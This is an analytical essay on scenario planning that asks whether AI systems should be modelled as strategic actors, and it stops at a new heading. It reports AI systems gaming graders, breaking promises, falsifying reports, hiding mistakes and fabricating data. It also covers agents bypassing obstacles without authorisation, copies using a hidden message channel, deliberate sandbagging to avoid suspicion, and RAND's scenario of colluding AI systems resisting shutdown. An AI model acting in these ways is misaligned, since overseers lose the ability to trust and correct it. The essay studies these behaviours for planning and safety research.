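# Representing AI systems as strategic actors in long-range scenario planning

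## What is scenario planning, and whom does it expect to act?

Scenario planning is a way for an organisation to prepare for a future that nobody can forecast with much confidence. Planners write a few contrasting descriptions, called scenarios, of how the world might look in ten or thirty years. They then ask how a proposed strategy would fare in each scenario, without treating any of them as a prediction. Oil companies, armed forces, ministries and scientific bodies all use the method, mostly for decisions that take a long time to produce benefits or to undo.

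Scenario planning broadly treats people, firms and governments as actors who make choices, and technology, like the birth rate, as something that happens to them. Advanced AI systems may not fit this division, because some may come to pursue their own goals and adjust their behavior in response to what planners do. How much that matters depends on where the division came from and how much of the method relies on it.

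### Why several futures and not one forecast

A forecast picks out one course of events, or a band around it, as the one to expect. Pierre Wack, an economist who ran the division that studied the business environment at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell from 1971 to 1981, argued in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are right more often than not. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will look much like today, so they go wrong just when the world shifts and a whole strategy falls out of date. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters put American growth for 1982 at 2.1%, but output fell by 1.8%. A large and well-respected oil company drew up a range for world oil demand in 1978, and by 1984 actual demand lay far outside it. The oil company's miss is more instructive because its forecasters had allowed for error but still assumed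 the same kind of world.

Planners write several scenarios so that nobody treats one of them as the forecast. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, gathered 405 statements of what a scenario is, kept 77 as genuine definitions and counted the words in them. Although researchers in the field complain of confusion, the definitions had a fairly plain common core. A scenario is a plausible, internally consistent story about the future that concerns forces outside the organisation and belongs to a set whose members differ in ways that matter. The preface to a workshop report from the IPCC (2023), the United Nations panel on climate science, gives much the same definition and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts".

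There is less agreement about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues (2017) refuse to do so, and they regard "best case" and "worst case" scenarios as disguised forecasts. They describe how the engine maker Rolls-Royce used scenarios without probabilities to assess investments. About 25 managers met for three days in early 2016 to write scenarios for 2040, and the company eventually cut twelve drafts to three: a highly connected world, a world in which India and China rival the United States, and a world that digital technology divides into winners and losers. From then on, anyone proposing an investment had to show how it would fare in all three, and management rejected proposals that did not show this.

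### Forces, uncertainties and actors

Planners build scenarios from driving forces, which shape the future but do not make choices or respond to the planner. Population ageing is the usual example, and the IPCC preface mentions prices and the rate of technological change. Some forces have outcomes that are already settled, which Wack called predetermined elements. In his example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Allahabad some days later. A critical uncertainty matters greatly to the decision, but nobody can yet tell its outcome. Scenarios in a set share their predetermined elements and differ over the critical uncertainties.

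A strategic actor is a party that has goals and decides what to do based partly on what it expects others to do. An example is a rival firm deciding whether to cut its prices.

Ramírez and colleagues draw two rings around the organisation doing the planning. The inner ring holds the parties it deals with directly, such as customers, suppliers, competitors and regulators. The outer ring holds whatever lies beyond its influence, such as demographics, ecology, energy prices and technology. Planners write scenarios about the outer ring and then work out how changes there would reshape the inner one. The distinction goes back to the social scientists Fred Emery and Eric Trist in 1965, and Kees van der Heijden developed it for scenario work in the 1990s.

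The diagram is useful, but it combines two questions that can have different answers, whether the organisation can influence something and whether that thing has goals. Demographic trends have no goals, and the organisation cannot influence them. A cartel of oil-producing states may also be beyond the influence of any one company, but it has goals, watches its customers and changes course when they do. On the diagram, its decisions would appear as "energy prices", in the same ring as the birth rate.

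### From Kahn's opponent to Shell's producers

From the start, scenario planning dealt with an adversary who made choices, rather than a world of impersonal forces. Its best-known founder, Herman Kahn, worked on nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the American military. By one account that Spaniol and Rowland relate, the writer Leo Rosten suggested the word "scenario", a term Hollywood had dropped in favour of "screenplay", and Kahn liked it because it stressed making a story over forecasting. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn constructed a series of hypothetical wars, with estimates of the dead and, as Farsight's *The eccentric world of Herman Kahn* recounts, descriptions of how the survivors would live and rebuild. According to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*, the book treated nuclear strategy as an application of game theory, the mathematics of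 choices whose results depend on what others choose. Deterrence is a clear case, since a threat to strike back works only through what the opponent expects.

At RAND, DeWeerd's *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction* (1973) distinguished the "context", the general environment of a political and military problem, from the "scenario", the events leading up to a particular crisis. DeWeerd thought the main fault of earlier defence scenarios was that analysts usually wrote them for a crisis or war the client had already picked. He wanted the context worked out more carefully.

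Kahn's approach reached business through Shell, where Wack and his colleague Edward Newland shaped the company's version of it. Wack's first attempt, at Shell's French subsidiary, produced four scenarios by combining whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce with whether the French government would keep or relax its restrictive oil rules. These were of little use because, as Wack found, combining obvious uncertainties led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. Top management could not see what to do with a more elaborate set for the whole company either.

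Matters changed when Wack's team studied what he called the principal actors: oil producers, consumers and companies. For each producing country, the team looked at how much oil it had and how much revenue it could usefully spend. Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink, so its government would do better to seek higher prices and perhaps hold back production. "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way," Wack wrote. Saudi Arabia had ample reserves but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend. By oil-company logic, the Saudis would pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but the team concluded that no Saudi government could do so in good political conscience. No major exporter had both enough oil and enough need for money to meet the demand everyone was projecting. A supply crisis, which had looked like one uncertainty among several, now looked close to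 predetermined.

Shell's planners presented this to top management in September 1972, and the oil embargo came in the autumn of 1973. In a history of its scenarios, Shell (2013) describes its decision makers as mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it. Wack gives a more modest account, in which the 1972 scenarios had put the disruption in 1975 and no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on them in the months that followed. Since both accounts come from inside the company, the episode is better evidence of how the method works than of how much it earned. The method was never really about prediction, as Harvard Business Review (2013) remarked in an article on Shell's scenarios. Most relevant here is that the scenarios began to persuade only after the planners stopped treating oil supply as a quantity and asked who controlled it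 and what those actors wanted.

In France a separate school made that step a formal part of the work. Its name, *prospective*, is close to "foresight" but also implies an awareness that prompts action, and its leading figure is Michel Godet. Arcade, Godet and colleagues describe the method in *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*. Analysts first find the variables that matter most, then study the strategies of the parties who control them, and only then write scenarios. They largely extrapolate from past trends for variables that the actors' moves barely affect, and study the actors for the others. In the paper's energy example, the key questions concern both a force (the demand for energy) and a group of actors (whether the member states of the oil cartel OPEC will stay united). Unlike Ramírez and colleagues, Arcade, Godet and colleagues also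 ask experts for probabilities and choose their scenarios from among the likelier ones.

### Three families of method

The methods now in use fall, for the purpose of comparing how they handle actors, into three families.

The simplest method is the matrix of uncertainties, which crosses two uncertainties, each with two values, to make four scenarios, as Wack's French grid did. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* gives the rule that the two axes should be the drivers that are most important and most uncertain for the topic. The planner then looks for a policy that holds up in all four scenarios.

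Other planners work with many variables and check the combinations for consistency. In morphological analysis, they list each variable's possible values and remove contradictory combinations. In a cross-impact balance, they score how each part of a scenario promotes or hinders the others, and keep the combinations whose parts support one another.

The third family starts from the parties. Actor analysis maps them, their objectives and their influence on one another. In a tabletop exercise, people play the parties and respond to a situation as it unfolds. There are also mathematical methods. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes "option games", which combine scenarios with game theory. A mining company considering a takeover, for example, can use them to weigh the value of waiting against the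 value of moving before its rivals.

These families do not quite match the schools that historians of the field distinguish. In *The scenario method*, Cabanes, Roger and Doganova (2023) link the matrix to the "intuitive logics" school of RAND and Shell, morphological analysis to the French, and cross-impact methods to a more statistical American tradition. They say that all three schools begin by identifying the players and their motives. But according to Cairns, Goodwin and Wright, in *A decision-analysis-based framework for analyzing stakeholder behaviour in scenario planning*, scenario methods either fail to address stakeholders' future behaviour or treat it informally. In *Augmenting the intuitive logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis*, Derbyshire and Wright (2016) make the related criticism that practitioners of the standard method look too much for what Aristotle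 called "efficient causes", the events that bring about other events. Aristotle also recognised final causes, the purposes for which things happen, and having purposes is what distinguishes an actor.

### Two assumptions

Scenario planners make two assumptions that they seldom have reason to state. The first is that driving forces do not react to the plan.

An oil company's decision can show why it matters what planners count as a force. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company is deciding whether to develop a large field whose oil will cost $60 a barrel to produce. World demand is falling as drivers change to electric cars, and a cartel of producing states is holding back output to keep the price up. Falling demand is a force, because the drivers do not know about the field and would not care if they did. If the planners also treat the oil price as a force, they will write one scenario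 at $80 a barrel and one at $50. The field gains $20 a barrel in the first and loses $10 in the second, so a board that thought them equally likely would expect to gain $5 a barrel and go ahead.

If the cartel can choose its output, it keeps the price at $80 as long as outsiders stay out. If they open large new fields, it raises output and lets the price drop to $50 to drive them off. The price then stays at $80 only if the company does not build. If it builds, it loses $10 on every barrel even though both scenarios were plausible, because the board's own decision determined which one came about.

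Whether a real cartel would do this depends on what its members want and can bear. A populous state that needs the revenue could not tolerate $50 for long, but a state with more money than it can spend might. The planner therefore needs to know the actor's goals. This is where the second assumption matters, that actors are people or groups of people whose interests the planner can learn by asking or observing them.

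Shell's team relied mostly on observation, inferring much of what a government would want from its reserves, population and spending needs. The Saudi oil minister later remarked in public that oil left in the ground would be worth more than money in the bank. The French analysts interview the actors. Arcade and colleagues admit that actors seldom reveal their own strategy, so the interviewer asks them about one another and pieces together a picture from partly true reports. This works tolerably well because the actors know each other and have recognisable aims.

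Scenario planners can misjudge even human actors. One of Shell's 1972 scenarios required producing countries to deplete their oil cheerfully for the benefit of consumers, which Wack dismissed as projecting the consuming countries' values onto the producers. Planners can also overlook an actor altogether. Chermack and colleagues summarise a 2006 case at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where leaders rejected scenarios that gave commercial and international partners a large role in space. Many of the leaders did so because they thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic.

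Scenario planning currently places AI in the outer ring with other technology. Chermack and colleagues list its introduction among the challenging conditions that businesses must address, along with wars, tariffs and climate change, and also mention it as a tool for building scenarios. Neither role covers a system that has its own aims and reacts to the plan. If some AI systems do pass the tests for being an actor, planners can no longer treat them as background conditions like the birth rate. Earlier planners used interviews and national circumstances to work out what the other side wanted, and it is not obvious what would replace those sources for an AI system.

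## When does an AI system count as an actor, and how many actors is it?

Shell's planners could work out what the Saudi government wanted partly because they already knew it was a single actor in the oil market. With an AI system, a planner has to decide whether it is an actor, and how many actors it is, before asking what it wants. A scenario can treat the same system as a driving force, a tool that strengthens a human actor, a delegate with some discretion, or an independent actor.

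In a hypothetical scenario set in 2032, an AI company leaves most of its research to an AI system. The system proposes experiments, divides the computing power among them, writes and checks the code, and trains the company's next model. Managers set yearly targets and read summaries. A regulator is considering a rule that would require the company to give outside testers sixty days with each new model before release.

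### Four ways to write the same system into a scenario

A regulator who treats the system as a driving force records only its effects, such as how fast the company's models improve. In one scenario they improve at today's pace and in another twice as fast, and the regulator asks whether a sixty-day delay is tolerable in both. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) takes this approach on a global scale. Its four scenarios all assume that advanced AI brings large benefits, and they differ only in the type and scale of the risks that reduce those benefits. Jackson compares AI risk to fire and recommends resilience. This is reasonable because backup power helps a hospital cope with an outage whatever caused it, but it would be less reasonable if the outage were caused by an actor that targeted hospitals without backup power.

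If the system is a tool, the company is the actor and the system makes it stronger. The regulator then asks how the company's managers would respond to the rule. They might move the research abroad, or release many small updates that fall outside the rule, and the system would help them do either faster.

A delegate acts for a principal but decides whatever the instructions leave open. Suppose the managers ask for six releases a year. The system finds that small updates fall outside the rule and divides one large model into six updates, although no manager thought of this. To an outsider, this looks the same as evasion ordered by a manager. But fining the managers would do less good than if they had ordered it, because they would first have to discover what the system was doing. The regulator would do better to look at the targets the managers set, the permissions they grant and how closely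 they review the work.

An independent actor pursues an aim that nobody gave it. The research system might, for example, favour successors that share its own dispositions. If it expects sixty days of testing, it can train the next model to behave well under test. Extending the testing to ninety days would then achieve little, but unannounced tests after release might help a good deal. A planner can also consider offering the system something it wants, which would be pointless with a driving force. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues for giving AI systems things they want that are easy to provide. One reason it gives is that a system has an incentive to act safely if it would lose these things when developers notice it acting dangerously.

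### Tests for choosing among them

Four questions help to decide which description fits: Does the system's behavior depend on what others do or expect? Do its aims persist over the planning period? Does it control resources? Can its principal correct it?

Dependence on others matters most, because it allows a plan to change the outcome it was meant to prepare for, as the oil company's new field did. The useful test is whether the system would act differently if it believed that others would respond differently. A thermostat reacts when someone opens a window, but it fails this test because it has no expectations about what that person will do next.

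Persistence is harder to judge for AI systems than for governments, because developers replace models quickly. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing one model family in June 2026 and that its successor was the company's flagship by mid-October. A thirty-year plan would outlast dozens of generations at that pace. An aim could still persist if each model passed it on to the next, or if the same kind of training kept producing it.

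Resources include computing power, money, passwords and the trust of people in authority. A system with none of these may still be an actor, but planners can usually leave it out, as they leave out most small firms.

Correction means that the principal can notice what the system is doing, stop it and change how it behaves. This helps distinguish a delegate from an independent actor, because a delegate's departures from instructions last only until its principal corrects them. It does not distinguish actors from non-actors, since an employee is an actor even though the company can dismiss them.

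A planner can start by asking whether the system's conduct depends on what others do or expect. If it doesn't, the system is a tool when the scenario depends on who is using it, and a force otherwise. If it does, the system is some kind of actor, and how far its aims persist and how far others can correct it indicate how independent it is. The invented research system clearly commands resources. Its managers can switch it off, but they read only summaries, so they may have little power to correct it in practice. Whether it responds to testers' expectations and whether it has an aim that outlives a single project are questions of fact, and evidence on existing systems bears mostly on the first.

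### What current systems do

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examines whether reinforcement learning produces models that do what their users and developers want, or models that do what they think the grader rewards. In this stage of training, an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training reinforces whatever scores well. Nobody can tell the two kinds of model apart in ordinary use, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want.

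To separate them, the researchers changed what the model believed. They wrote thousands of invented news articles, memos and manuals and trained two copies of a model on them. In the documents for one copy, the grader favoured a certain style of code and another party, such as the users, favoured the opposite. The documents for the second copy reversed the two preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. The measure is the difference between the copies in how often they used the style:

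gap = rate when the grader favours the style − rate when the other party favours it

A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points. The researchers needed the opposing party because, in their early trials, a model that learned only of the grader's preference might have inferred that users shared it and adopted the style to please them.

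The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of one training run. The run aimed at capability and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whether the opposing party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When neither party was the grader, the gap between the two changed little. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general.

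In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then faced a task that it could not finish without the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. At a late stage of training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the copies also widened in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

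The increase was clear on some coding-style tasks and doubtful on others. All of it comes from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and the released o3 had safety training that these versions lacked. Retraining a model on invented documents may also change more than the intended belief. But the method gave sensible results on models whose habits the researchers already knew. On one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for an ordinary open model, gpt-oss-120b, and 86 points for a version that Redwood Research had trained on tasks where it learned to cheat.

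For the o3 versions tested, this comes close to directly answering whether conduct depends on what others expect. It also creates a problem for the regulator. A tester would record broken promises in 9% of cases if the late version believed that honesty earned the reward, but almost ten times as many if it believed the opposite.

The work by Højmark and colleagues gives a planner much less to go on about persistence, because it does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification. The two could act very differently once nobody was grading them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives the usual account, in which a reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current episode, meaning a single task or attempt. Such a model has no thirty-year plan, but it may have a dependable habit that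 planners can work with.

Experience outside such experiments has been similar. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary system for disclosing misbehaviour, along with six reports. According to Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, the reports concerned models that hid mistakes and made up data. By mid-October, Forlini had counted 19 published cases, most from May or June. In several of these, an agent got around an obstacle in a way nobody had authorised, sometimes after raising the question of permission in its written reasoning.

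*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public documents and leaves out tests designed to provoke misconduct. METR believes that most of the 24 happened in real use, but warns that the public accounts often give very little detail. Planners cannot use either collection to estimate how common such conduct is, because companies chose what to publish and nobody has counted the tasks on which nothing went wrong.

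The OpenAI agents in these cases were mostly pursuing assigned tasks by means that nobody would have approved. That fits a delegate with poor judgement better than an independent actor. Forlini explains misalignment as a failure to follow instructions or an action the developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. This is broader than having the wrong goal, so 19 cases of misalignment do not imply 19 systems with hidden goals.

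### How many parties are there?

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A developer can run many copies of the same weights at once and give them different instructions. In the invented research company, one set of weights might run as 200 copies, divided into four groups with instructions to propose experiments, write code, check code or allocate computing power. The planner could count these copies as one party, four parties or 200, or count the company and its AI systems together as a single party.

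The choice affects how likely the parties are to act together. Suppose a failed safety test would embarrass the project, and hiding it from the managers works only if no party alerts them. Suppose also, again with an invented figure, that each party has a 5% chance of alerting them. If *n* parties decide independently, the chance that at least one alerts the managers is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| What counts as one party | Parties | Chance that someone alerts the managers |
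|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 | 5% |
| Each set of instructions | 4 | 19% |
| Each running copy | 200 | over 99.9% |
| The company with its AI systems | 1 | does not apply, since the managers belong to the party |

The bottom row is right for some purposes. For example, a foreign government that wants to know whether the company will sell to its rival may not care who inside the company decides.

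The calculation that makes concealment nearly impossible with 200 copies assumes that they decide separately. Copies of the same weights in similar situations will often reach the same decision, for the same reasons. Suppose the copies all decide alike 90% of the time, with a 5% chance in those cases that they all alert the managers, and decide separately the other 10% of the time. The chance that the managers find out falls to about 14.5%. A planner therefore can't learn much from the number of copies without some idea of how alike their decisions are.

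Identical copies of an AI system may work against each other if they have opposing instructions. A copy that checks code may expose the faults of one that writes it, and developers rely on this when they use models to grade other models. This does not always work. Forlini describes one case in which an automated grader failed to flag an agent's misconduct consistently, and another in which a grader tried to submit false reports of its own findings.

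Running copies can also coordinate by communicating. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a largely dormant German-language programming wiki as a private message board. This shows that separate copies can find a shared channel that their developer did not provide, though not that they shared an aim beyond their tasks.

How many actors a planner should count depends on where the systems' goals come from. Many people who work with these systems expect goals to come mainly from instructions, while training sets general limits on what a model will do. On that view, one set of weights can serve thousands of parties with different aims. Current practice supports this view a good deal, since the same model drafts a contract for one customer and attacks it for another.

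The o3 results show one way that counting actors by their instructions can fail. In an example that Højmark and colleagues selected, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray note indicated that a grader would reward even ones. A late version of the model answered 4. A disposition acquired in training had overridden the instruction, and every copy would have such a disposition. But Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as varying with the setting, so neither the weights nor the instructions will always be the right unit for counting actors.

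Even if AI systems get their goals from instructions, a scenario need not include thousands of parties, because control of computing power may be very uneven. If half of a country's AI capacity runs on one company's instructions, the scenario can reasonably treat that half as one party, include a handful of other large users, and leave everyone else in the background. Planners treat oil producers in much the same way.

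### Copying, retraining and concealment

Some properties of AI systems have no close parallel among the actors that planners usually study. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can make more copies, far faster than a government can expand its diplomatic service. In the research example, the company could go from 200 copies to 2,000 by reassigning machines, so the number of parties and their combined strength may change within a scenario as well as between scenarios. Shutting down a copy that misbehaves also leaves the others running, with the same dispositions.

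Other actors can change an AI system's objectives by retraining it, whereas analysts who study human parties generally take objectives as given and ask what each party will do to achieve them. The developer can retrain the system, and so can a thief with a copy of the weights or, in the invented company, the research system itself when it trains its successor. The change can also be unintended. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks OpenAI's training may have accidentally rewarded cheating, because a scoring program that fails to detect cheating still rewards it and makes it more likely to happen again.

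Changing a system's beliefs can be enough to change its behaviour, as the promise experiment showed, and a planner who asks only what the system wants would miss this. Corrections are hard to trust for the same reason. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may teach a model what its graders reward in a particular setting without changing its preferences.

Concealment is a more familiar problem, but the French analysts' remedy of asking the parties about one another is less promising when the parties are copies of the same system. An interview with the system itself may record only what it thinks the interviewer wants to hear. Højmark and colleagues describe gpt-5.5 treating a conflict between grader and user as a test, and then doing what the user would prefer. They also cite a case that Anthropic reported about its Claude Mythos model. The model had obtained the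 answers to a task without authorisation, and it handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Researchers have also deliberately trained models to have hidden goals, to practise finding them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a replica of a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit biases in the programs that scored it while concealing that it did so. Four teams had investigated the original in an auditing exercise. This work shows that a model can have a hidden goal and act on it, but not that such goals arise without deliberate training.

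Developers can study a model in ways that no oil company could study Saudi Arabia. They can put it in the same situation a thousand times, change one belief and compare the results. They can also read its written reasoning and measure its internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of attention to grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model had written nothing about it. These methods have weaknesses. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, cautions that some behaviour appears only over long periods and that future models may learn to omit or shape their visible reasoning. Most planners are also not developers, and the regulator in the example would depend on the company for access to nearly all of this evidence.

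### Will AI systems be independent actors at all?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that planners will need to model AI systems as independent actors. They accept that AI systems will probably keep becoming more capable, but deny that these systems must therefore gain enough power to cause a catastrophe. They argue that people who fear superintelligence have given up on keeping power from very capable systems and hope instead to give them the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on withholding power, through audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, access limited to what a task requires, and actions that people can reverse.

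They think market forces would help, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They compare four self-driving car companies and find that the safer ones did better commercially. So they would expect managers in the invented company to keep far more control than reading summaries would give them, and would write the system into the scenario as a tool or a closely supervised delegate.

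The argument depends on the judgement that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say this would make control much more tractable, so control will be harder if they are wrong. They recognise that people will be constantly tempted to let AI systems do larger tasks from end to end, and they expect the resulting risks to act as a check. That check works when people notice the harm soon enough. By Forlini's account, OpenAI learned of three of the four incidents it disclosed in mid-October at least two months after they happened. The essay also leaves out military AI, where governments may accept more risk than a car company can.

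AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that writes AI forecasts, disputes that control is enough without alignment and that advanced AI will spread slowly. Another critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, rejects the view that AI is merely a new tool but thinks many of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may still be right. Planners may therefore find that a policy such as limiting access holds up under several representations, even when their supporters disagree about everything else.

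People who expect AI systems to become independent actors usually also expect the systems' goals to become more coherent. They argue that training on many different tasks should favour general strategies, such as working out what the grader will reward, because these work on almost every task, while a trick learned for one task helps little with others. If a system also came to care about its score on later tasks, or about keeping its goals, it would have reasons to gain resources and resist correction.

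The o3 results support the early part of this argument, but the later part is still a forecast. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls present misalignment "still somewhat incoherent", but finds that it increasingly resembles a drive to do well in training and evaluations. This evidence gives planners good reason to include AI systems that respond to oversight, and weaker reason to assume that those systems will hold one hidden aim for decades. It makes sense to write the same system as a delegate in one scenario and as an independent actor in another, and to check whether the plan works in both.

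Treating AI systems as actors too readily also causes problems. If the research company releases an unsafe model, a planner who blames the system's hidden aims may overlook a manager who cut the testing budget. Invented motives are also easy to make vivid, which can distract planners from duller causes.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a danger that a search for an actor could miss, because no AI system has to plan it and each one might be following its instructions. Governments and markets serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI systems take over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to attend to what people want, and people lose bargaining power. Economic pressure, politics and culture can then reinforce one another. For example, firms that have replaced their staff may lobby for rules that make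 replacement easier.

One objection to this argument is that people may see what is happening and refuse to continue. Voters can still pass laws that protect their position, and institutions have survived large changes in who does the work. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the ability to pass and enforce such laws would also weaken. In the research company, the process might begin when a manager stops reading one weekly report because the system's recommendations have been sound for a year. The regulator could establish that the system has no goals of its own and still find, some years later, that nobody at the company understands the research well enough to answer the testers' questions.

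## What can a two-by-two matrix show when AI systems have their own goals?

Ramírez and Wilkinson (2014) note in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* that researchers have called the two-by-two matrix the standard approach to scenario planning. A planner who suspects that AI systems may have their own goals will probably try to represent that possibility in a matrix before trying anything more elaborate.

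### From a list of uncertainties to four stories

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether AI companies must give outside testers sixty days with each new model. Its staff first list what they do not know about 2032: how fast models will improve, how many companies will be able to build the best ones, whether the systems will share their developers' goals, whether the public will still trust the companies, and who will win the next election. They then rate each item on how much it would change their decision and how unsure they are about it. Public trust, for example, may be very uncertain but make little difference to whether testers find faults. Predetermined elements, such as the use of AI in writing software, go into every scenario. The staff keep two items that score high on both counts.

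Planners also have to check how the two drivers affect each other. If the two always moved together, two of the four cells would describe impossible worlds. UNDP, the United Nations development agency, includes this check in its guide to the method and warns that a driver with many links to others is often important but may add uncertainty.

Next, the staff define the two ends of each axis. UNDP asks for ends that are clear and specific, but even its own example mixes speed with fairness. The axis for the pace of AI adoption runs from "Rapid, equitable adoption" to "Slow, uneven adoption", which leaves no place for rapid adoption that benefits only a few people.

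Crossing the axes gives four cells. The staff write a story for each about how the world got there and who gained, then ask how the sixty-day rule would fare in all four.

Planners who follow these steps may still use the matrix in different ways. Ramírez and Wilkinson found that interpretations vary considerably even within the "intuitive logics" school, and they contrast reading the matrix as a grid with reading it as a set of frames. In a grid, the axes are scales on which the world has a position, and planners watch for signs of where it is heading. In a set of frames, the cells are four ways of looking at the same situation, and the axes serve mainly to make them differ, so planners don't need to know which cell the world is in. A vague axis spoils a grid but may do little harm to a set of frames. Ramírez and Wilkinson think the method is harder than it looks and want planners to choose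 openly between the two readings.

### RAND's eight futures

In July 2025, RAND published an enlarged matrix on advanced AI in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, is possible. They ask how it might shift power between countries, above all the United States and China. They looked for futures with large effects rather than likely ones, because even a small chance of catastrophe can call for a response.

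The team drafted a handful of scenarios and discussed them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. The interviewees often returned to how centralised AGI development would be, and were reluctant to describe the result as a simple win or loss for the United States. The final version therefore crosses two degrees of centralisation with four outcomes.

| | United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | AGI development halts |
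|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Because the columns are outcomes, a planner cannot test a strategy for keeping the United States ahead in a column where it is already ahead by definition. The planner can only work backwards and ask what must have been true for the world to end up there. Pavel and colleagues do this deliberately, borrowing from assumption-based planning, a RAND technique in which planners look for the assumptions whose failure would undo a plan. They discuss the main assumptions behind each of the eight futures.

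Actors' decisions also shape the rows. Pavel and colleagues chose centralisation partly because American policy can change it, for instance through export controls on advanced chips. They also write that the two axes are "not fully independent". If training became cheaper, more actors could build AGI and no single country could easily dominate. Earlier geopolitical decisions can in turn change how many actors there are.

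In these futures, AI is mostly something that states, companies or other groups possess. In Cold War 2, the United States and China hold roughly equal AGI and arm themselves with it. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China considers military action because it fears falling behind permanently. Pavel and colleagues treat alignment, the matching of AI systems' goals to human intentions, as an assumption. In the future led by a coalition of democracies, they assume that policymakers and developers can make the systems reliable and keep their behaviour in line with human priorities. They call this a significant assumption and say that researchers still dispute whether and how anyone could achieve it.

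Authoritarian Advantage rests on a stronger assumption, which gets less discussion. Dictators often get bad advice because their subordinates fear them, and AGI systems might solve this because they would be "inherently loyal and presumably truthful". The experiments on OpenAI's o3 give some reason to doubt this, since a model that has learned to please whoever grades it could flatter a dictator as readily as a human subordinate would.

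The AGI Coup is the only scenario in which AI systems clearly become independent actors. Companies race to build AGI and use it to speed up their research until they have superhuman systems, while armies hand it more and more critical tasks. Safeguards fall short, and the systems coordinate and pursue goals that nobody intended. They become so essential that people who notice the misbehaviour cannot switch them off. A coalition under AGI control becomes the dominant power, and the United States and its adversaries both lose.

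Pavel and colleagues list four assumptions behind this story: capable AI systems can come to seek goals that conflict with humanity's interests, human oversight and technical safeguards fail to stop them, the systems can and will collude, and together they can overthrow governments. They acknowledge that no existing research has shown collusion on this scale. They do not describe how the coup would happen, because models of human regime change fit AGI poorly.

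The AI systems in this future have resources, allies and freedom from correction, but no stated aims beyond their "own benefit". Nobody could work out whether this coalition would trade with people, keep a bargain or put up with a rival, because its needs are unknown. Shell's planners knew what the Saudis needed and could reason from that.

The scenario's position in the table is also odd. The row is for worlds in which one actor leads, yet the story has several companies racing and many AGIs that must coordinate. The row is based on the number of developers, but the plot depends on how many AI parties there are and whether they act together. The column also groups very different problems. In The Wild Frontier, both powers lose ground because AGI is cheap and spreads to corporations, criminals and political radicals. Tighter control of chips might help there, if governments could enforce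 it, but it would do little about a few well-supplied companies whose own systems were colluding.

Pavel and colleagues conclude that the challenge of alignment underlies all their scenarios. Scenario planners usually choose the most important and most uncertain factors as axes, so alignment would have been a strong candidate.

### A chart of speed and concentration

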